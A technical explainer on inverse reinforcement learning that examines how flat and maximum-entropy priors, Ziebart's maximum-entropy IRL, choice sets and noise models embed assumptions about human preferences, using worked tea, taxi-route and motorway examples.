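# Maximum-entropy priors over reward functions and the assumptions they make about human preferences

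## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why a prior is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how good it is, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function by hand is hard when several things matter at once. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. The designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must keep tuning the function until the car also leaves safe gaps in front and behind. Recordings of human drivers are much easier to obtain, so researchers try to infer the reward function from them.

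Behaviour alone never determines which reward function a person has. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore also uses a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that the learning system holds before it sees any behaviour. Researchers who know nothing about the person often choose a flat prior, with equal density on every reward function in some set, or a maximum-entropy prior, which spreads probability as widely as some stated constraints allow. Both are attractive because they seem to assume nothing about the person, though that may not be true.

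### Tea, coffee and the formal set-up

Suppose Ana starts each morning at the kitchen counter and makes either tea or coffee. The standard formalism for describing her mornings is a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations she can be in (at the counter, drinking tea, or drinking coffee), and its actions are the things she can do ("make tea" or "make coffee"). The transitions give the probability of each next state for each state and action. Here every transition is certain, and after either drink Ana is back at the counter the next morning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always make tea". The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state.

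Rewards arrive over time, so the formalism also needs a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state is the expected discounted total:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

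An optimal policy makes this as large as possible from every state. It also helps to have a symbol, $Q^*(s,a)$, for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. Both of Ana's drinks lead back to the same counter, so everything after the drink cancels:

$$Q^*(\text{counter, tea}) - Q^*(\text{counter, coffee}) = \gamma\,[R(\text{tea}) - R(\text{coffee})]$$

Always making tea is therefore optimal exactly when $R(\text{tea}) \geq R(\text{coffee})$.

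IRL reverses the calculation. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the task as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. In Ana's case, the learner watches what she does in the mornings, knows how the kitchen works, and tries to recover the three numbers in her reward function.

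### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A year of tea gives the learner one inequality for those three numbers. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee fit, as do 5 and 0, or 101 and 100. Zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then optimal, including Ana's. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with first noticing this difficulty, including the degenerate all-zero solution. A problem is ill-posed when its data don't determine a single solution, as here. More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that even exact knowledge of the policy leaves many candidate rewards, whether the person acts optimally or somewhat below the optimum.

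Even if we exclude the zero reward as a technicality, different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the agent's chosen action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain this choice, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

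The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states a membership test for optimal agents in terms of advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then return to the policy than to follow the policy throughout. A reward function is in the feasible set if no action has a positive advantage in any state. For Ana, the feasible set consists of every triple of numbers with $R(\text{tea}) \geq R(\text{coffee})$, which is half of the space of reward functions.

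This ambiguity matters because reward functions in the feasible set can lead to different advice. Suppose the tea runs out, and the trip to fetch more has a reward of −0.5 for Ana. If tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, she should make the trip, but if tea is worth 1 and coffee 0.9, she should stay home and drink coffee. Both reward functions fit her choices on every recorded morning, so a household robot deciding whether to go to the shop needs some way of choosing between them.

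### What the prior does

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing ways of choosing among feasible reward functions into three. The first is to pick any member of the feasible set, but in several empirical studies the chosen reward often failed to carry over to new settings. The second is to plan for the worst member, which tends to produce overcautious policies. It also requires a bound on the size of rewards, because without one the worst case is infinitely bad. The third is to average over the feasible set using weights, which a prior supplies.

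An algorithm can implicitly assume a prior even when none is stated. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the observed policy is complete and optimal, the algorithm of Ng and Russell returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero for every state. The algorithm therefore implicitly assumes that most states are worth little to people, though nobody had described it that way.

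Bayes' rule makes the weighting explicit:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R) \times P(R)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function given the observed behaviour. $P(R)$ is the prior. The middle factor is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function $R$ would have behaved as observed. Computing it requires an assumed model of how rewards lead to choices. Ramachandran and Amir use a noisy model, in which the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$. The person is more likely to choose better actions, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably they do so.

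For a worked case, let $d = R(\text{tea}) - R(\text{coffee})$, allow only the values $-1$, $0$ and $+1$, and set $\alpha\gamma = 1$. The probability that Ana makes tea is then $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Here is what one morning of tea does to two different priors, one flat and one that leans heavily towards coffee:

| | $d=-1$ (prefers coffee) | $d=0$ (indifferent) | $d=+1$ (prefers tea) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
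| Likelihood of tea | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Flat prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Posterior from flat prior | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Coffee-leaning prior | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Posterior from coffee-leaning prior | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

After ten mornings of tea, both posteriors put about 0.98 on $d=+1$, so the prior soon hardly matters for this question. Under the noisy model, the ten teas are also some evidence against the all-zero reward, which would make such a run a coincidence. But adding 5 to the reward of both drinks leaves $d$ unchanged, and so doesn't change the likelihood of any choice between them. However many mornings the learner observes, the ratio between the posterior probabilities of the original and shifted reward functions stays equal to their prior ratio. This matters once Ana can skip the drink and do something else with the time.

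### Entropy and the wish to add nothing

If the prior carries that much weight, it would be good to have a rule for choosing one that does not depend on anybody's hunches. The best-known candidate is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. For "Ana prefers tea" against "Ana prefers coffee":

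- probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 give $H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ bit;
- probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give $H \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$ bits.

To apply the principle, the user expresses known facts as constraints on the distribution, then chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. For a finite list of options with no constraints, this is the uniform distribution. Constraints move it away from uniform only as far as needed to satisfy them. If we know only that the average of $d$ in the example above is 0.3, the maximum-entropy probabilities for $-1$, $0$ and $+1$ are 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495.

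In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) wanted two people with the same information to assign the same prior. He thought a distribution with lower entropy than necessary would add assumptions that the information does not warrant. He also argued for maximum entropy on the ground that a long run of trials can produce the maximum-entropy frequency pattern in more ways than any other pattern compatible with the constraints.

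Rewards are usually continuous quantities, though, and there the definition needs an extra ingredient. Jaynes's formula for a density $p(x)$ is

$$H = -\int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\, dx$$

where $m(x)$ is the base measure, the weighting of possibilities that counts as even before any constraint applies. If the only information is that $x$ lies in some range, the distribution that maximises this entropy is $m(x)$ itself, rescaled to sum to one. So the principle spreads probability evenly relative to a standard of evenness that somebody else has to supply. Jaynes was candid about it. He called the dependence on $m$ the shortcoming of the principle as it then stood, and proposed to fix $m$ by listing the transformations (a change of units, say) that ought to leave the problem as it was. A bare declaration of complete ignorance he considered "too vague to define any mathematically well-posed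 problem". This is a more modest position than the one people sometimes attribute to maximum entropy, and a flat prior over rewards inherits the difficulty, since a density that is even in one description of the rewards need not be even in another.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the principle of maximum entropy directly to reward functions. When no other information is available, they write, one may take the rewards of different states to be independent and identically distributed, and a researcher who is "completely agnostic" can use the uniform distribution between a lower and an upper limit. (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), instead applies entropy to a distribution over decisions.) Independence follows Jaynes's advice not to assume correlations without evidence. But under an independent prior, learning that Ana loves Earl Grey doesn't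 change the probability that she likes Assam, which is fairly odd. Ramachandran and Amir themselves drop independence for adventure games, because they expect neighbouring states in those games to have related rewards.

### Four places where an assumption can enter

The prior is only one way assumptions about people can enter the inference, and it is easy to attribute the effects of other assumptions to the prior.

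One is the set of candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir consider only bounded functions of the current state, partly to avoid overfitting. If Ana cares about having chosen her drink herself, and not just about what is in the cup, no function of the three kitchen states can represent that. Leaving out a reward function gives it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

The learner also needs a prior over the remaining candidates and a model of behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli treat the model of behaviour as something the user must specify before the IRL problem is complete. They work with perfect optimisation and two kinds of noisy optimisation. Ana may fit none of these models. If she makes tea out of habit, because the kettle is nearer than the coffee machine, all three will lead the learner to mistake the effect of the kettle's position for a preference.

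The learner also has to assume which actions the person considered, though this assumption gets less attention. It affects the likelihood, which compares the chosen action with the alternatives. If Ana never noticed that there was coffee in the house, her choice of tea is no evidence about how much she likes coffee. If she considered four drinks instead of two, indifference would give tea a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so choosing it is stronger evidence that she likes tea.

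### Substantive and useful are different questions

A prior is substantive, as the term is used here, if it makes some claims about people's preferences or choices more probable than others without evidence. The question is whether flat and maximum-entropy priors over reward functions are substantive and, if so, which claims they favour.

Read loosely, the definition fits every prior. "Ana prefers tea to coffee" must be at least as probable as "Ana prefers tea to coffee and to cocoa", because the second claim includes the first. The definition should therefore compare only rival claims, where logic does not dictate the difference in probability. For example, under a flat prior, the rewards of tea and coffee might be independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, which favours neither drink. But the probability that the two rewards differ by more than 1, half the largest possible gap, is only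 a quarter. If a gap above 1 counts as a strong preference, the prior odds are three to one that Ana's preference is mild, before she has made a single drink. Lazzati and Metelli raise a similar objection about choices. A uniform prior over a cube of rewards can make one policy more probable than another, and they argue that it therefore encodes knowledge its user does not have.

A prior can be substantive in this sense and still work well. Ramachandran and Amir tested a uniform prior on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using the behaviour of two simulated agents that acted reasonably but not optimally. Their method recovered both the rewards and good policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, even though the true rewards came from a bell-shaped distribution that the prior did not match. This is decent evidence that the prior is useful, but not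 much evidence that it is neutral, because the experimenters drew each state's reward independently, as the prior assumes, and did not test the method on human behaviour.

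## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how it works and what it assumes

The best-known use of maximum entropy in IRL is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It maximises the entropy of a distribution over what a person does, then returns a single reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions. Because it shares a name with maximum-entropy priors, people sometimes mistake it for a neutral prior over rewards. Many of its assumptions about people enter through the list of things the person could have done.

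### Matching the driver's averages

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how taxi drivers choose routes. Call a complete route from start to destination a trajectory, $\tau$. Each trajectory has features, which are measured properties such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and $f(\tau)$ lists them. The method assumes that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features:

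$$R(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots$$

The learner wants the weights $w$. What it can measure is $\tilde f$, the average of each feature over the driver's recorded trips. It therefore looks for a distribution $p$ over routes that reproduces those averages:

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\, f(\tau) = \tilde f$$

This condition comes from earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. If reward is a weighted sum of features, then average reward is the same weighted sum of average features. A model that matches the driver's average features therefore earns the same average reward as the driver, even if the true weights are unknown.

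Matching averages still allows too many behaviors, including ones no real driver would show. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing all 12 bridges on that trip.

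### From entropy to exponentiated reward

Ziebart and colleagues choose the highest-entropy distribution over trips that matches the averages. It spreads the interstate miles and the bridges over many plausible trips, and makes particular streets more likely only as far as the averages require.

To find this distribution, attach a multiplier to each constraint and maximise

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln p(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

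The multipliers $w$ enforce the feature averages, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\ln p(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot f(\tau')}$$

Routes with equal reward are equally likely. A route with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with 3 more units is about 20 times as likely.

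The multipliers $w$ were introduced to enforce averages, and the calculation up to that point did not involve what the driver wants. Reading them as the driver's reward weights is an extra step. It amounts to assuming that the driver is a noisy optimiser, whose probability of taking a route rises exponentially with the route's reward.

The remaining job is to find the numbers. The learner picks the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of a trip is $w\cdot\tilde f - \ln Z(w)$, and its gradient is

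$$\tilde f - \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, f(\tau)$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average observed features minus the average features expected under the model. If the model's routes contain fewer motorway miles than the driver's, the learner raises the motorway weight and recomputes the difference. When the difference reaches zero, the observed and expected averages match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same solution. In a deterministic environment, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where the search could get stuck.

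The sum over routes takes a lot of computation because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start, adding up weights at each junction. Snoswell, Singh and Ye found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the published versions of this procedure compute the required quantities only approximately, and the original authors confirmed this to them. The exact version by Snoswell and colleagues recovered rewards better in their experiments.

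### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 test used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues represented the road network around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They split the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, cyclic or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403. Each route had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type.

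Each model predicted the route of an unseen trip from its origin and destination. The comparison included maximum-margin planning, which looks for weights that make the driver's route score better than all others by a margin. It also included the noisy model that Ziebart and colleagues took from Ramachandran and Amir, which applies the exponential to each action separately instead of to whole routes.

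| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report statistically significant improvements on every measure. The gain in distance matched is only about one percentage point over the best competing model. The gain in log-probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gives a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action-based model does.

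The method predicts taxi routes well, but the study doesn't test whether the weights match what any driver values. It also fits one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the model treats differences in taste between drivers as noise in one driver's choices. Those differences may be large. The companion paper cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a popular route planner. In the paper's own survey of 21 students, none of seven routes between two familiar points ever got more than eight votes.

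### When luck decides part of the route

On a road map, the driver's turn determines the next street. In other settings, an action's outcome can be partly random, so a trajectory depends on both the person's choices and chance. Ziebart and colleagues could not compute the exact distribution over trajectories efficiently in this case. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and approximated each trajectory's probability as proportional to its exponentiated reward times the probability of its chance events.

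The approximation can go badly wrong. Suppose a driver can take a quiet road with a certain reward of 1, or a tunnel that is clear half the time, for a reward of 4, and jammed half the time, for a reward of −4. The tunnel's expected reward is 0, so the quiet road is better. The 2008 formula weights each action by its expected *exponentiated* reward:

- quiet road: $e^1 \approx 2.7$;
- tunnel: $0.5\,e^{4} + 0.5\,e^{-4} \approx 27.3$.

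It therefore predicts that the driver takes the tunnel 91% of the time. Under its distribution over trajectories, the tunnel is also clear on more than 99.9% of trips through it, as if drivers could choose the traffic. If a driver sensibly avoids the tunnel, a learner using this model would have to distort the weights to explain that choice.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey by Takayuki Osa and colleagues, points to maximum *causal* entropy, which Ziebart developed in 2010, as the remedy. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in the person's own choices, each given what the person knows at the time:

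$$H_{\text{causal}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The probabilities of chance events stay fixed at their true values. With the same multipliers for the feature averages, the problem becomes to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, and one can solve it backwards in time. At the last decision, the policy that maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \ln \pi(a)]$ has $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, and the maximum it reaches is $\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. That maximum is the value of arriving at the decision. Feeding it into the decision before, and so on back to the start, gives

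$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

The causal version averages over chance events before taking the exponential. This gives $e^0$ for the tunnel and $e^1$ for the quiet road, so the driver takes the quiet road 73% of the time. The reward weights still come from maximum likelihood, and the gradient is the observed features minus the expected features. When outcomes are deterministic, the causal version and the original give identical answers.

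### Entropy over behaviour is not entropy over rewards

In both versions, the maximum-entropy distribution is over behaviour, and the reward function is a single estimate, given by the fitted $w$. A maximum-entropy prior over rewards is instead a distribution over possible values of $w$. A learner can use either one alone, or combine them by using the maximum-entropy behaviour model as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

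Several texts blur the distinction between a distribution over reward functions and one over trajectories. Arora and Doshi introduce entropy-based methods as a way to get "a distribution over potential reward functions" while avoiding bias, but in the next subsection they correctly describe maximum-entropy IRL as recovering a distribution over trajectories. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that the method "aims to find a distribution over reward functions", but their equations maximise entropy over trajectories and fit a single weight vector. The survey by Osa and colleagues, which the textbook recommends, has "a distribution over behaviors" at the corresponding point, and the mathematics is fine in all three texts.

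The distribution over routes is non-committal, but the weights that produce it can imply arbitrarily strong preferences on the driver's part. Calling the resulting reward function "non-committal", as Snoswell and colleagues do, is therefore a milder version of the slip. Even *Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes finding the cost weights with the least commitment.

The distinction matters because someone who believes the method returns a distribution over rewards will expect it to show how uncertain the estimate is, and it doesn't. Take a driver who chooses between the motorway and two other routes, with motorway use as the only feature. Four motorway trips out of 10 and 400 out of 1,000 give the same motorway weight, 0.29. The standard error is about 0.65 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so after 10 trips we can't say whether the driver likes motorways. A navigation system that should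 check with the driver when the evidence is weak couldn't distinguish the two cases from the weight alone.

The confusion also makes it easy to misapply Jaynes's argument for maximum entropy. Here, the argument supports a way of predicting routes from averages, but not a flat prior over reward functions, which needs its own base measure and defence. The 2008 method's prior is closer to unexamined than neutral, since maximum likelihood returns the peak of the posterior under a flat prior on $w$. Ziebart and colleagues also note that allowing for uncertainty in the measured averages adds a penalty on the size of each weight, which is equivalent to a Laplacian prior like the one implicit in Ng and Russell's algorithm.

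### One driver, two opposite preferences

Now look at how the list of routes affects the answer. A driver uses the motorway on 40% of trips between home and work. The only feature is whether a route uses the motorway, with weight $w$, and the learner lists $n$ other routes, each with reward 0. The model's probability of the motorway is $e^w/(e^w + n)$. Setting it equal to 0.4 gives

$$w = \ln\left(n \times \frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)$$

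| Other routes listed | Inferred motorway weight | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.41 | dislikes motorways |
| 2 | +0.29 | likes motorways |
| 3 | +0.69 | likes them more |
| 10 | +1.90 | likes them a lot |

The driver did the same thing in every row, but changing what counts as a route is enough to change the inferred preference from disliking motorways to liking them.

The inference is reasonable in both of the first two rows. If the driver was actually choosing between two routes, 40% is less than an even share, but if there were three, it is more. The learner rarely knows which options the driver had in mind, and the recorded trips don't show them. In the survey of students in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 18 of the 21 liked driving on interstates, three didn't care, and nobody disliked them. If one of the 18 took the interstate on 40% of trips, a learner with a list of two routes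 would wrongly infer that the student disliked interstates.

Adding features such as travel time would change the numbers, but they would still depend on the list of routes. Trips with different numbers of routes would help more. If a driver takes the motorway 40% of the time whether there are two routes or three, the two-route trips imply $w = -0.41$ and the three-route trips imply $w = 0.29$. No single weight fits both, and the poor fit would reveal a problem to the learner. Using the weight from one list on the other can produce large errors. The two-route weight predicts 25% motorway use among three routes, and the three-route weight predicts 57% among two.

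The taxi study had to make such a decision too. To save time and limit cycles, Ziebart and colleagues compared each recorded trip with a smaller fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than with every path up to a certain length. This seems sensible, since drivers don't consider routes that circle the same block many times. But it also makes an assumption about which routes drivers do consider, and the learned weights depend on that assumption.

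Choice-set misspecification is a mismatch between the options a person considered and the options the learner assumes they considered. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied it in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), with simulated people crossing a 20-by-20 grid that contained varying amounts of lava. The simulated person picked the best path from one set, and the learner interpreted the choice as if it came from another. The mismatch often did little harm. The worst results came when the person's set lacked the best path overall and only partly overlapped with the learner's. The best path available to the person, a long one through lava, could then be the worst path in the learner's set, and the learner could conclude that the person liked lava.

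### Red buses and blue buses

The motorway example is a version of an old problem in the theory of choice. In the exponential model, the odds between two options depend only on their own rewards:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{R(a)-R(b)}$$

The odds between two options do not change when other options appear or disappear, because the other options cancel out of the ratio. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this property in 1959 as an axiom of choice behaviour. Conversely, any positive probabilities that obey the axiom can be written as exponentiated rewards divided by their sum.

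In the standard counterexample to Luce's axiom, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at one to one. The two buses are equally good, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips, and car use falls from a half to a third. Most people would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other trips between the buses.

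In the motorway example, $n$ should be 2 only if the two side routes are distinct alternatives, such as one by the river and one over the hill. A driver who takes the motorway has then turned down both, which is real evidence of liking motorways. If the second route differs from the first by only one block, it is a near-duplicate, like the blue bus, so $n$ should be 1. Counting it separately would add false evidence that the driver likes motorways.

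Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with the action-based model using three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits probability at each fork, so it gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. They reasonably count this as a fault, because the split changes on the return trip, when the forks come in a different order, and because the best policy may not be the most probable one. But a half, a quarter and a quarter is also the sensible answer to the bus problem. If the two routes that share a stretch are nearly the same route, the action-based model gives the right probabilities, though only because of where the roads happen to divide.

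Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a direct repair in *LESS is More* (2020), where LESS stands for "limiting errors due to similar selections". They divide the weight of each trajectory by the amount of company it has:

$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau,\tau')}$$

Here $s$ measures similarity, from 0 for unrelated trajectories to 1 for identical ones, and the sum includes the trajectory itself. (For continuous motions the sum becomes an integral.) Each bus now counts for half, so the car keeps its 50%. In a user study, this model explained people's choices better than the plain exponential model. It also gave more accurate inferences in toy environments where the true reward was known. Bobu and colleagues then applied it to demonstrations on a robot arm with seven joints.

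For the driver with two side routes of similarity $s$, LESS replaces $n = 2$ with an effective number of $2/(1+s)$. The inferred weight falls from 0.29 at $s = 0$ to −0.41 at $s = 1$, crossing zero at $s = 1/3$. LESS therefore removes the arbitrary jump in the weight when a duplicate route is added, but someone still has to decide how similar the river road and the hill road are. Bobu and colleagues measure similarity on the features of the trajectories. If motorway use is the only feature, all side routes are identical, and the inferred weight is −0.41, a dislike of motorways, however many side routes the learner lists.

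### Putting the base distribution in view

Snoswell and colleagues restate the method in a way that shows where the list of routes enters. In place of maximising entropy, they look for the distribution $p$ that matches the feature averages while staying as close as possible to a base distribution $q$ over trajectories. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\min_p \sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

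The same steps as before lead to $p(\tau) = q(\tau)\,e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}/Z(w)$. For maximum-entropy IRL, $q$ contains only the environment's probabilities for the starting state and each chance event. This yields the 2008 formula for uncertain environments without the original heuristic argument, but it does not remove the optimism about tunnels. The causal version addresses that by changing what the entropy covers.

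Relative-entropy IRL is the same calculation with a different $q$, which includes a baseline policy for the person. Snoswell and colleagues show that, when all trajectories have the same length, maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which the baseline policy picks actions uniformly at random. The base distribution $q$ plays the same role as the base measure $m(x)$ in Jaynes's formula for continuous quantities, and is just as necessary.

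For the motorway driver, the weight becomes a difference between two log-odds:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} - \ln\frac{q(\text{motorway})}{q(\text{other routes})}$$

The base driver uses the motorway on half of trips if there is one other route, and on a third if there are two. Saying that a driver likes motorways therefore means that they use them more than the base driver would. If the base driver also used the motorway on 40% of trips, the weight would be zero. A designer could take $q$ from records of other drivers or from a language model, and the inferred likes and dislikes would then be relative to that $q$.

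A uniform base can also give longer routes more total weight because there are more of them. Suppose every junction offers three ways on and each road segment has a reward of −1. There are $3^L$ routes of $L$ segments, each with weight $e^{-L}$, so their total weight is $(3/e)^L$, or about $1.1^L$, which grows without limit as $L$ increases. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that the sum $Z$ can fail to converge even when every reward is negative. In this example, if the penalty per segment is less than $\ln 3$ (about 1.1), the model has no well-defined distribution over routes unless the set of routes is restricted.

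### What else the model takes for granted

The designer chooses the features, and the reward function cannot account for anything they leave out. The features in the taxi study describe roads and turns but not the weather or the time of day, yet 15 of the 21 students in the survey changed their route with circumstances such as rush hour or fresh snow. Arora and Doshi also cite a proof by Neu and Szepesvári that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how the designer scales the features, even when they are the correct ones.

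The model assumes a fixed noise level. The formula $e^{w\cdot f}$ has no separate parameter for how careful the person is, so carefulness also affects the size of the weights. A driver who cares a great deal but pays little attention looks the same as a careful driver who hardly minds either way. Ratios between weights avoid this problem, so it makes sense to express the weight on a left turn in seconds of motorway driving, as Ziebart and colleagues do. But the ratios are reliable only if carelessness is constant. If a driver values the motorway at 2 more than a single side route, they take it on 88% of trips when alert, but they might pick at random when tired. If half the trips are tired ones, the motorway share is 69% and the inferred weight is 0.80, which describes the driver in neither condition. If the tired trips also have more left turns, the ratios shift too.

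Under the model, mistakes are less likely the more reward they lose. A mistake that loses 3 units of reward is about 20 times less likely than the best choice, and mistakes that lose the same amount are equally likely. This describes occasional slips reasonably well, but systematic mistakes need a different model of behaviour. For example, a driver who always underestimates the queue at one particular bridge can repeatedly make the same mistake despite a large loss of reward, and the model will fit this as a preference for the bridge.

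Economists derive the same equations without assuming that people make errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two literatures. In the economic model, a person always picks the best option, but the reward of each option includes a taste that the observer cannot see. If these hidden tastes are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random to the observer and obey the exponential formula exactly. The entropy term in the causal version then equals the expected contribution of the hidden tastes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour for its own sake. They also mention a third interpretation, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the cost of gathering information about the options.

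Choice data of this kind can't show which of these explanations is right, but the difference matters for a system meant to help. A navigation system should correct the 12% of trips on the side route if they are slips, but leave them alone if the driver had a reason each time. The economic version also explains the problem with the buses. Someone who hates buses today hates both colours, so the hidden tastes for red and blue are not independent. Rawat and Rust call the distributional assumptions restrictive and say they are popular largely because they make the computation manageable.

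### What the guarantees cover

With this many assumptions, why do people use the method? There is a good theoretical argument for it as a way of predicting behaviour. Suppose a forecaster knows only the feature averages and must announce a probability for each route. After each trip the forecaster pays a penalty of $-\ln$ of the probability announced for the route the driver took. Let $p^*$ be the maximum-entropy distribution. For *any* true distribution $p$ with the right averages, the expected penalty is

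$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln p^*(\tau) = \ln Z(w) - w\cdot\tilde f$$

The right side doesn't depend on $p$, so the forecaster does equally well against every driver with these averages. Any other forecast does worse when the driver's true distribution is $p^*$, so the maximum-entropy forecast has the best worst-case performance.

With two side routes, the maximum-entropy forecast gives the motorway a probability of 0.4 and each side route 0.3. Its average log loss is 1.57 bits per trip, whichever side route the driver prefers. A forecast that favours the first side route, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, has an average log loss of 2.52 bits per trip if the driver never takes that route.

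The method also has the performance guarantee from the start of the derivation, that anyone who matches the driver's feature averages earns as much reward as the driver. This holds for any true weights, provided that reward is linear in the listed features. It also holds fairly well with limited data, since the error bounds that Ziebart and colleagues give grow only with the logarithm of the number of features.

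These strong results answer the worry that the method infers patterns in the driver's routes that the averages don't support, but they don't establish what the driver likes. The forecaster who lists one side route and the forecaster who lists two each have the best worst case relative to their own list, yet one reports that the driver dislikes motorways and the other that the driver likes them. Both also match the driver's 40%, so both pass the performance test on this commute.

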